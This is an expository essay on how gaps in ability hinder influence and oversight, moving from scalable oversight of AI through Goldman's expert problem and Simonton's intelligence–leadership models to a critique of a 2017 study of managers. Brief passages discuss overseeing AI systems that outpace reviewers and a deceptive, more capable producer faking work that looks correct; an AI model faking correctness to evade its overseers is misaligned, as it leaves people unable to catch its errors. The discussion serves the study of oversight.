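# Capability gaps as barriers to influence and oversight

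## What a capability gap is and the two directions in which it can act

A capability gap is a difference in ability between two parties on the task at hand. Most people encounter one when they see a medical specialist. Suppose a cardiologist tells a patient to take a drug for life, but the patient feels well and would rather not. The cardiologist has a problem of influence, because the best reasons for the drug may be ones the patient cannot follow. The patient has a problem of oversight, because they must judge a diagnosis they could never have reached themselves, then decide whether to accept it, ask for a second opinion or walk out. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces the patient's problem to Plato's dialogue *Charmides*, in which Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender.

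Both problems now arise between people and AI systems. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stood since 1859. Yet Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models given real tasks from the research group Epoch AI met the group's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its capabilities index. A system can be far better than nearly everyone at one task and worse than an ordinary colleague at another, so it makes little sense to describe the gap between it and people without naming the task.

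Influence means changing what another party believes or does, whether by persuading, leading or teaching. Oversight means understanding and judging another party's work well enough to correct or stop it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines oversight of AI research as the extent to which an actor understands the process and exercises informed control over it.

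Besides skill, an overseer needs authority, willingness to step in, a correct picture of the situation and coordination with other overseers, according to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026). A nurse who spots a wrong dose but has no authority to stop the infusion fails at oversight even though there is no capability gap. Overseers also don't always need the same skill as the party they oversee. According to *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025), an organisation may train people to detect an AI system's failures without making them experts in the system's task.

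Researchers call the hardest version of the problem scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes Bowman and colleagues' 2022 definition of it as supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task".

### Ability, knowledge and speed

A gap in general ability shows up across many unrelated tasks, and intelligence tests are meant to measure it among people, whereas a gap in knowledge is confined to a field. On Goldman's account, an expert has a large stock of true beliefs about a field and the skill to apply them to new questions, which doesn't require being more intelligent than a non-expert. For example, a physicist may think faster than a dermatologist and still know almost nothing about skin.

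Explanation can close part of a knowledge gap, but it does much less to close a gap in general ability, because the less able person is also worse at following explanations.

An overseer with enough skill and knowledge to check a system's work can still fall behind if the system works too fast. Suppose a program writes 100 pages of code a day, and an equally skilled reviewer can read 20 of them carefully. After five working days, 400 pages have gone unread. Chan and colleagues expect automated researchers to create this kind of pressure by producing more experiments, code and decisions that need review in a given time. They also note that AI systems leave extensive logs of their work and that overseers can use AI tools of their own, both of which could ease the pressure. There is little research on how these effects balance out. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*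 reports no known literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output.

Studies of managers are mostly about gaps in general ability, and studies of experts and novices are mostly about gaps in knowledge. Comparisons between people and AI systems tend to mix all three kinds of gap. A result about one kind is therefore weak evidence about another, even where the two look alike.

### The four possible answers

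A wide gap might hinder influence, oversight, both or neither.

If a capability gap hindered only influence, a much more capable AI system would struggle to persuade people, but people could still check its work. This would be good for safety but wasteful, because people would ignore sound advice until someone verified it.

The reverse case, in which the gap hinders oversight but leaves influence intact, is the most worrying because the system can change people's minds and they cannot tell whether it should have. Their agreement would be poor evidence that the system was right. They would need protections that do not depend on their ability to judge its arguments, such as limits on what it may do or another checker they have reason to trust.

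If the gap hinders both influence and oversight, the system's arguments fail to persuade people and its mistakes go unnoticed. People would then have to choose between leaving the system's work unused and using it on trust. Being hard to persuade also doesn't protect them from a system that already writes their software or moves their money, since a hidden fault in the code does damage whether or not anyone found the code convincing.

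If the gap hinders neither influence nor oversight, a capable system can persuade people, and people can catch it when it is wrong. The remaining difficulties are those of dealing with any adviser, such as conflicts of interest and laziness about checking.

The effect of a capability gap may depend on its size. A speaker might benefit from a modest lead but be hurt by a huge one, or a checker might cope well until the gap reaches a certain size and badly beyond that.

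### Why influence and oversight can come apart

Influence can succeed for almost any reason. Once the patient takes the pills, the cardiologist has influenced the patient, whether through the argument, the white coat, a kind manner or a frightening story. Oversight is stricter because it requires the patient to accept good advice and refuse bad advice. If nine in ten of the cardiologist's recommendations are sound, a patient who accepts them all is very easy to influence and ends up right nine times in ten, but exercises no oversight because they catch none of the errors.

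Among forms of influence, this contrast is weakest for teaching, because a pupil has to understand the lesson. If the capability gap is too wide for the pupil to understand it, teaching fails even where persuasion is unaffected.

Goldman divides what experts say into esoteric statements, whose truth a novice cannot judge from personal knowledge, and exoteric ones, which lie outside the specialty and which a novice may be able to check. Much of an expert's argument consists of esoteric statements, and a novice also struggles to judge how strongly they support the conclusion. Goldman therefore looks for evidence about the experts themselves. A patient or other novice choosing between two rival experts might reach a correct verdict by considering how each responds to the other's objections, whether further experts agree, what credentials and appraisals each has earned, what interests might bias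 them, and how often each has been right before.

Goldman qualifies this. If one expert answers every objection and the rival answers none, that suggests the first knows more, but quick and smooth replies may only show good coaching. The number of people who agree with an expert can also mislead. A guru's thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion if they would have agreed with whatever the guru said.

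Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that these are the right signs to look at but denies that novices can use them reliably. A well-prepared debater will outshine a genuine expert who lacks debating skill. Agreement among experts counts only to the extent that they reached it independently, but scientists properly rely on one another all the time, and judging how much reliance is too much requires knowledge of the field. Levy thinks people mostly use such signs to extend trust from sources they already believe to new ones, which doesn't help anyone who began with the wrong sources.

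This seems right about debates and head counts, but it applies less where outcomes are easy to see. Anyone can count how often a weather forecaster correctly predicts rain, for example. Levy also concedes in a footnote that judging between competing answers arguably takes less expertise than working one out from scratch. Much of the hope for overseeing a stronger party depends on that possibility.

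### Why checking can be easier than finding

Someone who could never have found an answer may still be able to judge it, so a large gap in the ability to produce work need not prevent oversight of that work. For example, a person looking for two smaller whole numbers that multiply to 8,633 can try dividing it by each prime number in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) and will succeed on the twenty-fourth attempt, with 89. A person who is given the answer, 89 × 97, can confirm it with a single multiplication.

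How far this holds depends on the task. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives sudoku as a case where checking is far easier than solving. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits a general population would take years. Preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and thorough tests spare a reviewer much of the tedium of reading code.

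The online essay *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* argues that people generalize too much from cases where verification is easy. The class of problems called NP is defined by having solutions that are easy to verify, so it is unsurprising that verification looks easy there. The essay's counterexample is a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Writing one is trivial, but no general method can decide whether any given program halts.

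A person who orders a program can still reject any whose halting is not obvious, and keep doing so until they get one that plainly halts. This works if the producer is honest or careless. If the producer wants to deceive, it works only if they can't make a program falsely appear to halt, and a more capable producer is better at faking this. It is also easier to confirm a specific problem than to confirm that there are none. If a second doctor sees a shadow on a scan, they can point it out for the first doctor to check, but confirming that nothing is wrong with the patient would require someone to look everywhere.

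In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, AI safety researcher Jan Leike described the idea that evaluation should be easier than generation as a common theme of scalable oversight. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme example of a task where the idea holds. It runs to 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The certificate gives people excellent grounds for accepting the result, but the checks do not explain the proof, as Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

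### Standard deviations, the normal curve and single peaks

Researchers usually express gaps between people's abilities in standard deviations (SDs). The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. For example, the scores 85, 95, 100, 105 and 115 have an average of 100 and lie 15, 5, 0, 5 and 15 points away from it. The squares of those distances average 100, and the square root of that, 10, is the standard deviation. The person with 115 is therefore 1.5 SDs above the average. Most intelligence tests set the average at 100 and the SD at 15 or 16, so on a test with an SD of 15, a person who scores 130 is two SDs ahead of a person who scores 100. Because the unit describes a person's place among other people, it is an awkward measure of the gap between a person and an AI system.

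Intelligence scores roughly follow the normal curve, a symmetrical bell shape with most cases near the average. On a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about 683 of every 1,000 people score between 85 and 115, about 23 score above 130, and about one scores above 145. About 341 score between 85 and 100, but only 21 score between 130 and 145. If people can follow only speakers who score somewhat higher than they do, a very able speaker has a small natural audience.

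A single-peaked relation, also called curvilinear or an inverted U, rises to a maximum and then falls. For example, listeners might rate a speaker 5 out of 10 when the speaker's lead over them in ability is zero, 6 when it is one SD, 5 when it is two and 2 when it is three, which puts the peak at one SD. A researcher who measured only leads of zero and one would report that ability helps. A researcher who fitted a straight line through leads of zero, one and two would get a flat line and might conclude that ability makes no difference. If the ratings were instead 5, 6, 6.5 and 6.6, there would be no peak, because the benefit of a larger lead would shrink without becoming a loss. The finding that highly intelligent managers receive lower ratings is a claim about a true peak. Establishing such a peak requires enough people beyond it, and a normal distribution has very few people there.

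## Simonton's models of intelligence and influence in groups

Long before anyone tested the idea on managers, psychologists suspected that a person could be too intelligent to lead a group. The American psychologist Leta Hollingworth described this pattern among schoolchildren in *Gifted Children* (1926). She wrote that the popular leader of a group with an average IQ of 100 was likely to score between 115 and 130. Above 130, a child's chances of leading such a group seemed to fall, and beyond 160 they were very small. But a child with an IQ of 160 might well lead a group that averaged 130.

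Her evidence came mostly from her own observation of which children became leaders, and she described one case in detail. J., a nine-year-old boy with an IQ of 190, took almost no part in play at an ordinary New York school and had never won a class election. He then joined a special class with an average IQ of 164. Before the school year ended, his new classmates had elected him editor of the class paper, "because J. knows so much", and then classroom monitor. The next year they made him captain for contests against other classes.

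Hollingworth attributed much of the change to language. J. used words such as "reciprocal" and "capitulate", which most children of nine or ten didn't understand. He also had no interest in tag, and the other children didn't care about the things he wanted to discuss. She thought that very bright children don't try to lead groups far below them in intelligence, so some of J.'s earlier lack of influence may have been his own choice.

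One boy's change of class is weak evidence, and the average IQ may not have been the only thing that changed. Hollingworth pointed out that very gifted children were usually the youngest in their classes and therefore among the smallest, and that boys in long trousers disliked following a boy in short ones. She also reported contrary findings. Other investigators had found more popular leaders among gifted children, including those with IQs above 140, than would be expected by chance. Teachers rated 59 Californian children with IQs of at least 135 on a scale where 1 was best and 3 was average. The children's leadership rating was 2.41, which was their weakest on the list of traits but still better than average.

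Her explanation was that the brightest leaders probably came from schools where the average was high. This may be right, but it does not easily explain one of her own examples, a child she knew of with an IQ above 180 who organised a group averaging 125, more than 55 points lower. She attributed this partly to the child's physique and temperament, and described the whole subject as "little studied".

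### The "communication range"

Hollingworth later wrote that leadership would not form, or would break up, if the leader was more than about 30 IQ points above the led. In *The Outsiders*, an essay in the journal of a high-IQ society, Grady Towers (1987) inferred from this that genuine communication becomes impossible across such a gap. Towers called the idea a "communication range" and acknowledged that Hollingworth had never stated it.

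The popular version extends her claim about children choosing leaders to a "communication range" that is supposed to cover any meaningful conversation between any two people. In *The Myth of The 30 IQ Point "Communication Range"*, the blogger Neuroskeptic (2017) traced the term to Towers and found no data behind it.

Towers's quotation also replaces Hollingworth's allowance for rare exceptions with an ellipsis. Her example was an eleven-year-old boy with an IQ close to 180 who ran for class president among classmates aged about sixteen. When a rival's supporter objected to a president in knee pants, the boy pointed to a portrait of George Washington, also in knee pants. He won by a large majority.

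Applying her number to adults raises another problem. Children's IQs at that time compared mental age with actual age, so a ten-year-old with an IQ of 130 could do the intellectual work of a thirteen-year-old and was three years of mental growth ahead of the average ten-year-old. A 30-point difference between adults doesn't represent years of mental growth.

### Superiority and comprehension

In 1985, the psychologist Dean Simonton published four mathematical models of intelligence and influence, each building on the one before. He summarises them in *Abstracts 1-199*, a catalogue of his publications. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) explains their assumptions, then tests the last model on managers. All four models concern gaps in general ability and assume that intelligence is normally distributed, with an average of 100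 and a standard deviation of 16.

In the superiority model, people accept influence from anyone who is better at solving problems than they are. A person's influence is therefore the share of the group who score lower. Someone with an IQ of 100 is ahead of 50% of people, someone with 116 is ahead of 84%, and someone with 132 is ahead of 98%. Another 16 points would add only two percentage points. Simonton concludes that beyond an IQ of about 120, further intelligence makes a negligible difference to influence. Influence never falls as intelligence rises, however, so in this model nobody is too intelligent to lead.

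The comprehension model adds the condition that followers must understand the leader. More intelligent people tend to propose more sophisticated solutions and express them in more complex language, and both can be hard to follow. The model assumes that listeners can understand a speaker whose IQ is at most one standard deviation, or 16 points, above their own, a limit called the comprehension range. A speaker with an IQ of 132 still scores higher than 98% of people but can now influence only the roughly 14% who score between 116 and 132.

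The speaker's best position is the one with the most people in the 16 points below it. People are most common near the average, so the best score is 108, with 38% of the population in the range from 92 to 108. The location of this peak follows from the one-SD limit, which the model assumes.

### Criticism from above

A leader with an IQ of 108 would have a large audience, but about 31% of people would be more intelligent and able to find fault with the leader's proposals. The criticism model, as Antonakis and colleagues describe it, accounts for these people by making influence depend on the share of people who are less intelligent than the speaker but can follow, minus the share who are more intelligent and can challenge the speaker.

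Suppose a speaker stands z standard deviations above the group's average. Let Φ(z) be the share of the group who score below the speaker, and let c be the comprehension range in standard deviations. The share who can follow is Φ(z) − Φ(z − c), and the share who can criticise is 1 − Φ(z). Subtracting the second from the first gives:

influence = 2Φ(z) − Φ(z − c) − 1

This closed form and the derivation of its peak are new working, done here from the model's assumptions, and do not come from Simonton.

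If the speaker's ability rises slightly, the speaker overtakes a few people. Each of them stops being a critic and becomes a follower, so each counts twice. At the other end of the range, the speaker loses a few people who can no longer keep up. Influence peaks when the gain equals the loss, which happens when 2φ(z) = φ(z − c), where φ is the height of the normal curve. That height is proportional to e^(−z²/2), so taking logarithms gives ln 2 − z²/2 = −(z − c)²/2. Solving for z gives:

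z = c/2 + (ln 2)/c

For c = 1, the peak is at 0.5 + 0.69 = 1.19 standard deviations, which is an IQ of about 119. Simonton gives the same figure.

| SDs above average (z) | IQ | Share who can follow | Share who can criticise | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.341 | 0.500 | −0.16 |
| 1.19 | 119 | 0.307 | 0.116 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 132 | 0.136 | 0.023 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 148 | 0.021 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
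| 5 | 180 | 0.00003 | 0.0000003 | 0.00003 |

A person of average intelligence does worst in the table, because half the population can criticise them. Influence becomes positive at an IQ of about 105, peaks at 119 and then falls towards zero without becoming negative again. Very able speakers have hardly any critics or listeners. In a city of a million people, a speaker five standard deviations above the average would have about 31 people within the comprehension range. The model therefore predicts that people will ignore such a speaker rather than oppose them.

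The model is crude in places. In the model, a listener 15 points below the speaker understands everything, while one 17 points below understands nothing. Anyone even slightly more intelligent than the speaker counts as a critic and cancels out one follower, although in a real meeting a single respected critic might persuade everyone else to reject the speaker. More realistic assumptions would probably move the peak without removing it. As long as comprehension fails at some distance and most people are near the average, few people will understand a speaker who is far enough above them.

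A more serious objection is that people often follow leaders whose reasoning they don't understand. A patient may take a cardiologist's advice because of the doctor's credentials or record, as Goldman's work on experts and novices suggests. A speaker can also persuade a few able listeners who then explain the idea to others in simpler terms. The model leaves out both kinds of influence, so it is best read as applying when a speaker has to persuade people directly and by argument.

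### Groups with different averages and aims

In the stratification model, the IQ at which influence peaks rises with the group's average IQ. If a group averages 110, the best IQ for its leader is about 129, or 19 points higher. The same person could therefore be too intelligent to lead one group and not intelligent enough to lead another. Simonton predicts a high correlation between a group's average IQ and the IQ of its most influential member.

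Hollingworth's J. fits this reasonably well. In a class averaging 164, the best score for influence would be about 183, which is close to J.'s 190. In a class averaging 100, he would have been more than five standard deviations above the average, where the model predicts almost no influence. The fit is weak evidence, since Hollingworth's observations and the models express a similar idea and J. is only one child.

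The model's arithmetic also implies that a speaker's ideal lead over the group average is smaller when the members are more alike. Suppose listeners can still follow a speaker 16 points above them, but the members of a research team vary only half as much as the general population, with a standard deviation of 8 points. The comprehension range is then two of the team's standard deviations, and influence peaks 1.35 standard deviations above the team's average. That is a lead of about 11 points, compared with 19 in a group as varied as the general population.

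The best lead also depends on the group's goals. Antonakis and colleagues explain that 1.2 standard deviations applies when social and task goals have roughly equal weight. The lead should be smaller when the group's goals are mainly social and larger when they are mainly task-related.

Friends planning a holiday want a leader who understands them and whom they can understand, and it matters little if someone cleverer could have found a better hotel. A leader who seems too cerebral may also seem aloof and unrepresentative of the group. In a team designing a bridge, a mistake could be disastrous, so members have good reason to listen when someone more able finds a flaw. The team's leader has to be hard to fault, even if this makes them harder to understand.

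If the formula is extended so that each critic counts w times as much as a follower, the peak moves to c/2 + ln(1 + w)/c. With c = 1, the best IQ is 108 when criticism doesn't matter, 114 when a critic counts half as much as a follower, 119 when they count equally and 126 when a critic counts double. Simonton gives a leader–follower gap of between 8 and 20 points, depending on the version of the model. These results are close to both ends of that range, with an 8-point lead for comprehension alone and a 19-point lead when criticism has equal weight.

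The most influential person does not necessarily make the best decisions. Antonakis and colleagues cite research on American presidents in which the more intellectually brilliant performed better in office, but the brightest had won their elections by the narrowest margins.

### Whether leaders can make themselves understood

The models assume that leaders show their intelligence honestly and do not "dumb down" what they say. A fixed comprehension range makes sense only under this assumption. Antonakis and colleagues justify the assumption by arguing that a simplified message may seem condescending to less intelligent listeners and unsophisticated to the speaker's peers and to people who are even more intelligent. If leaders did simplify and everyone accepted the result, comprehension would stop mattering and the superiority model would apply, in which more intelligence never reduces a leader's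 influence.

Neither reason seems strong enough to fix the range at one standard deviation. Listeners can only resent a simplification they notice, and few patients feel insulted when a doctor says "heart attack" instead of "myocardial infarction". The worry about seeming unsophisticated applies mainly to mixed audiences. A physicist can write equations for colleagues and a popular book for everyone else, but a manager explaining a plan to directors and trainees in one meeting has to choose one level. An AI system might avoid that choice, and so widen its comprehension range, by giving each listener a separate explanation.

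A better reason to expect some limit is that the difficulty may lie in the idea itself. Plain words can replace technical ones without loss, but a plan with twelve interacting parts is still hard to follow when each part has a simple name. The leader can announce the conclusion without the reasoning, but then followers accept it on trust. Making a hard idea easier also takes time and a skill in teaching that not every intelligent person has.

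The formula shows how much depends on the speaker's success.

| Comprehension range (c, in SDs) | Best position (SDs above average) | Best IQ | Influence at the best position | Influence at IQ 148 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.64 | 126 | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 1.19 | 119 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 122 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 128 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2.64 | 142 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

As the comprehension range c grows large, the peak moves outward without limit, at roughly half of c. Being understood by people up to three standard deviations below, instead of one, raises the influence of a speaker with an IQ of 148 from almost zero to 0.50. A very able speaker would therefore have good reason to simplify, even if some listeners found it condescending. The peak also moves outward when the range is very short, because few people can then follow the speaker at any level, and the best remaining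 strategy is to have few critics.

Between those extremes, the peak hardly moves. It is never lower than 1.18 standard deviations above the average, and any comprehension range from 0.83 to 1.67 standard deviations puts it at an IQ of 119 or 120. Finding a peak there would support the general shape of the model but reveal little about how far below a speaker people can be and still follow. That would require measuring how steeply influence falls beyond the peak. At an IQ of 148, the model predicts an influence of about 0.01 with a comprehension range of 0.83 standard deviations and 0.09 with a range of 1.67.

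## The test on managers and the evidence against it

No one tested Simonton's models directly for more than thirty years. In 2017, Antonakis and colleagues looked for the predicted peak by comparing the intelligence of several hundred managers with what their coworkers thought of them as leaders.

### The managers and their raters

The study covered 379 middle managers with an average age of 38. Most worked for seven multinational companies, in industries such as insurance, food manufacturing and banking. They were spread across 30 countries, with more than a third in Switzerland.

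Each company's human resources office supplied the names of about 12 people who worked with each manager: six to eight subordinates, three or four peers and the manager's boss. This stopped managers from choosing people who liked them. In all, 2,905 people filled in an anonymous questionnaire, an average of nearly eight per manager.

The questionnaire covered 13 leadership styles. Ten are typical of effective leaders and include inspiring people with a vision, paying attention to individuals, forming a strategy, and removing obstacles. The other three are typical of poor leaders: watching for mistakes, stepping in only after something has gone wrong, and avoiding decisions.

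The intelligence measure was the Wonderlic Personnel Test, a supervised test with a 12-minute limit. Time and logistics often prevented managers from taking it, so only 171 of the 379 have both a score and a full set of other measurements. They came from four companies and had about 1,280 raters. Their scores averaged 25.3, with a standard deviation of 6.2. Doubling a Wonderlic score and adding 60 gives a rough IQ, so their average IQ was about 111.

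The missing scores probably had little effect on the results. Managers with and without a score did not differ detectably in personality, age or gender. A second analysis that included all 379 managers and adjusted for the missing scores gave similar results.

Intelligent managers might differ from others in ways that affect their ratings, so Antonakis and colleagues controlled for age, gender and five broad personality traits. They also removed average differences between companies, countries and years, since raters in one country may be more generous than raters in another, and corrected for the imprecision of the tests. The full model had 38 predictors, or one for every four or five managers, which is a lot for a sample of 171. Their simulation found that 38 columns of random numbers would explain about 23% of the variation in ratings in a sample of that size, compared with the 55% explained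 by the full model.

### The predicted peak and the observed one

The predicted peak depends on the followers' average IQ. Nobody tested the followers, so Antonakis and colleagues assumed an average of 106, which is typical of clerical staff according to the test's publisher. Adding a lead of 18 points gave a predicted peak of 124.

To look for a peak, they added the square of each manager's test score to the statistical model. Without it, the model can only fit a straight line, in which every extra point of intelligence has the same effect. The squared score lets the line bend, and a negative coefficient on it means the line bends downwards.

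The coefficient was negative for all ten effective styles and statistically significant for eight, seven at the 5% level and one only at the 10% level. In the analysis of all 379 managers, it was significant for six. On average across all the styles, adding the squared score raised the share of variation explained by about 0.03, compared with 0.005 for the straight-line effect of intelligence. The average peak was at a Wonderlic score of 30.05, an IQ of about 120.

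These eight results are not independent, because raters who admire a manager tend to give high marks for everything, and the effective styles correlated with one another at around 0.6. But the bend remained when Antonakis and colleagues dropped the controls for company, country and year, and when they left out the one manager whose score looked unusually high. It also appeared in raters' overall satisfaction with the manager and in their views of the manager's effectiveness. When the model predicted ratings for managers whose data were not used to fit it, its average error was 0.33 points with intelligence included and 0.37 without.

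Antonakis and colleagues expected ratings of the three bad leadership styles to follow the opposite curve, lowest for managers with an IQ near 124 and higher for those far above or below it, but they found no significant effect of intelligence on any of the three. Raters gave very intelligent managers lower marks for inspiring and organising people but did not rate them as more neglectful or fault-finding.

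The four-point difference between the predicted peak and the observed one is small enough to be chance. Antonakis and colleagues also suggest that they may have set the followers' average too high, or that these managers' work was more social than the model assumed. The model's formula gives a lead of 14 points instead of 18 if each critic counts about half as much as each follower. The agreement is less impressive because the theory, with an unmeasured average and an adjustable weight for critics, could have fit a peak anywhere from about 114 to well above 124.

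The test was also partly a new analysis of existing ratings, because Antonakis and House had used some of the data in a 2014 study of a different question.

### How steeply the ratings fall

The slope is how much the ratings change with intelligence at each point on the curve. A slope of 0.55 means that ratings are 0.55 standard deviations higher for one more standard deviation of intelligence, about 12 IQ points among these managers. The published slopes are averages over the eight styles with a significant bend. The last column gives an estimate of how many of the 171 managers scored above each level, assuming normally distributed scores.

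| Wonderlic score | IQ | Published slope | Slope implied by the published peak | Managers above this score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 106 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 110 |
| 25.3 | 111 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 86 |
| 32.5 | 124 | −0.37 | −0.17 | 21 |
| 35 | 128 | −0.61 | −0.34 | 10 |

The two columns of slopes should match but don't. The slope of this kind of curve changes at a constant rate. If it is 0.33 at a score of 25.3 and reaches zero at the published peak of 30.05, it should be −0.34 at a score of 35. The published slopes instead reach zero at about 28.7, which would put the peak at an IQ of 117.

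The likely cause is a mix-up of units. Statistical programs often express the squared score in units of its own standard deviation, which is larger than that of the plain score, and a formula that treats the two as equal exaggerates the bend. Correcting for this brings the slopes close to those implied by the peak. If this explanation is right, the ratings fall a little over half as steeply as the paper reports, and the fall is harder to distinguish from a flat line.

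The fitted curve is also symmetrical around its peak at 30, so a manager who scores 35 (an IQ of about 130) should get the same ratings as one who scores 25 (about 110), and a manager who scores 40 (about 140) the same as one who scores 20 (about 100). A manager who scores 35 is rated about 0.14 standard deviations below one at the peak, or 0.3 if the published slopes are correct. The ratings averaged around 2.7, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, so the difference is roughly a tenth of a point at most.

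This symmetry comes from using a squared term. In Simonton's criticism model, influence falls more slowly than it rises, and a leader two standard deviations above the group's average still does much better than an average one. A squared term can also mislead when there is no fall. Suppose ratings rose steeply up to an IQ of 115 and then stayed level, as they roughly do in the superiority model, where extra intelligence never hurts. A symmetrical curve fitted to those ratings would still bend downwards and could show a peak that doesn't exist. It would be safer to fit one line to the managers with IQs below 120 and another to those above, then test whether the upper line slopes down.

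Even that test would include very few managers in the part of the curve that matters most. On a normal curve, about 38 managers would have scored above the peak and about ten above 35. If the followers' average was 106, only three or four managers were two standard deviations ahead of their followers. Nobody was three ahead, since the highest score was 43, an IQ of about 146. The true counts may be slightly higher, because the scores had a somewhat longer tail at the top than a normal curve.

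### Explanations other than comprehension

The study measured managers' intelligence and the ratings they received, but not whether the raters understood their managers. In Simonton's explanation, that understanding connects intelligence to ratings.

The pattern across leadership styles gives little support to the idea that followers can't understand what a brilliant manager says. If that were the cause, the fall should be clearest in the styles that depend most on communication. But inspirational motivation, which is largely about putting a vision into words, had the weakest bend of the eight styles, and it was not statistically significant in the larger sample. The bend was stronger for environmental monitoring, which means watching for opportunities and threats outside the team. However, the differences between styles are small, and general admiration for a manager may blur them.

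The ratings also average marks from subordinates, who according to the theory are the ones who fail to understand, with marks from peers and bosses, who are the likely critics. A low average could therefore come from either group.

Promotion could produce a similar curve even if followers understood everything. Suppose a company has 20 middle managers with an IQ of 135, of whom ten lead well and ten lead badly. If it promotes eight of the good ones to senior posts, two good leaders and ten bad ones remain in middle management. The most intelligent middle managers would then get poor ratings because the best of them had been promoted. *Being Smart Is Not Enough* (Bergner, 2020) provides some evidence that this could happen. In its study of 123 business leaders, those with higher cognitive ability were more likely to hold top-level posts, had higher incomes and received slightly better ratings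 from their supervisors.

### Larger studies of ability and success

Larger bodies of evidence mostly show that more intelligence helps. In 2004, Judge, Colbert and Ilies published a meta-analysis that combined results from 151 samples on intelligence and leadership. Antonakis and colleagues cite its estimate of 0.17 for the correlation between tested intelligence and how effective people think a leader is. A correlation that size accounts for about 3% of the variation in perceived effectiveness.

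The positive correlation doesn't rule out a peak, because it measures only the straight-line trend. Among the 171 managers, intelligence also had small positive correlations with all ten effective styles, ranging from 0.04 to 0.18, even though the relationship seemed to be curved. Most leaders in most samples are probably below an IQ of 120, where both accounts predict that more intelligence helps.

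Malcolm Gladwell's *Outliers* (2008) popularized the idea of a threshold near 120, suggesting that further IQ points bring no measurable real-world advantage. Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, tested this on 48,558 people from four long-running studies in the United States and Britain that measured people's ability when they were young and followed them into later life.

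Higher ability was associated with better results on most outcomes and made practically no difference to the rest. Allowing for a curved relationship added only about 0.001 to the share of variation explained, compared with 0.03 in the study of managers. Brown and colleagues found no threshold beyond which higher scores stop helping and no harm from very high ability. Their sample is also far better for studying very high ability, because if the scores follow a normal curve, about 1,100 of the participants would have an IQ above 130, compared with roughly ten of the managers.

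However, the study addressed a different question. Its outcomes included education, income, health, depression, well-being and sociability, most of which depend largely on how well people run their own lives. Ratings by followers do not appear among the topics under which libraries index it. A brilliant physicist whose team can't understand her explanations could still be healthy, content and well paid. The results make it unlikely that great intelligence is a general social handicap, but there could still be a modest penalty in leadership ratings.

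Even for income, the benefit may fade near the top. PsyPost's *More intelligent individuals earn more money overall* describes a Swedish study of 59,387 men who had taken cognitive tests for military service at 18 or 19. Higher scorers generally earned more, except among the very highest earners. This suggests a plateau, perhaps because luck and family background matter more at that level, but does not show that intelligence reduces anyone's pay.

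### Perceived leadership and actual performance

Ratings are relevant to oversight as well as influence, because raters are judging managers' work and may not give credit for a job done well. If very intelligent managers achieved more than their colleagues but received worse ratings, their raters would have misjudged them and they would have lost influence. If they achieved less, the low ratings would be accurate. The study of managers can't distinguish between these cases because it had no measure of results independent of the raters.

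Antonakis and colleagues warn against reading their findings as evidence that high intelligence makes leaders worse. They expect intelligence to matter greatly for objective results and in senior strategic posts. Their view fits research that Bergner reviews, in which cognitive ability predicts a leader's success better when success is measured by something like a team's output than by someone's opinion of the leader.

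*How Do You Find a Good Manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2024) measured managers' performance directly in an experiment. It randomly assigned managers to several teams and accounted for team members' skills, so that a manager could not look good just by having a strong team. A good manager had about twice as much effect on a team's performance as a good worker. Managers with higher fluid intelligence (the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems) did better, as did those who were good at economic decisions. People who volunteered to manage did worse than people chosen by lottery, partly because they overestimated their social skills.

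The abstract of the 2026 journal version, *How do you identify a good manager?*, mentions only economic decision-making as a strong predictor, so the separate role of intelligence is less certain. The measure also seems to matter outside the laboratory. In a large retail company, Weidmann and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in manager quality raised a store's annual sales by $4.1 million, or 25%.

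Chief executives are a useful comparison because they have risen much further than middle managers. Wai and Rindermann, cited by Antonakis and colleagues, found that people in the top 1% of intelligence are heavily over-represented among the heads of America's 500 largest companies, so very high ability does not stop people from reaching such posts. But boards of directors choose chief executives, and directors may be much closer to them in ability than the average employee is. Antonakis and colleagues think the best IQ for a chief executive is probably well above 120, because the work has more to do with strategy and less with personal relationships.

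### Presidents and voters

*Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance* (Simonton, 2018) reviews research comparing American presidents' intellect with expert ratings of their time in office.

No president from the eighteenth or nineteenth century took an intelligence test, so Simonton had to work from biographies. Assistants removed identifying details from the accounts of 39 presidents, from George Washington to Ronald Reagan, and other people then marked which adjectives fitted each account. One group of adjectives that tended to occur together included "artistic", "inventive", "curious", "intelligent" and "wise", and Simonton called this quality intellectual brilliance.

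It correlated at 0.56 with ratings by 846 experts on the presidency. Of the 14 qualities that emerged from the adjectives, it was the only one with any link to presidential greatness. Five other predictors, such as years in office and leading the country in wartime, explained 77% of the differences in the ratings, and adding it raised that share to 82%.

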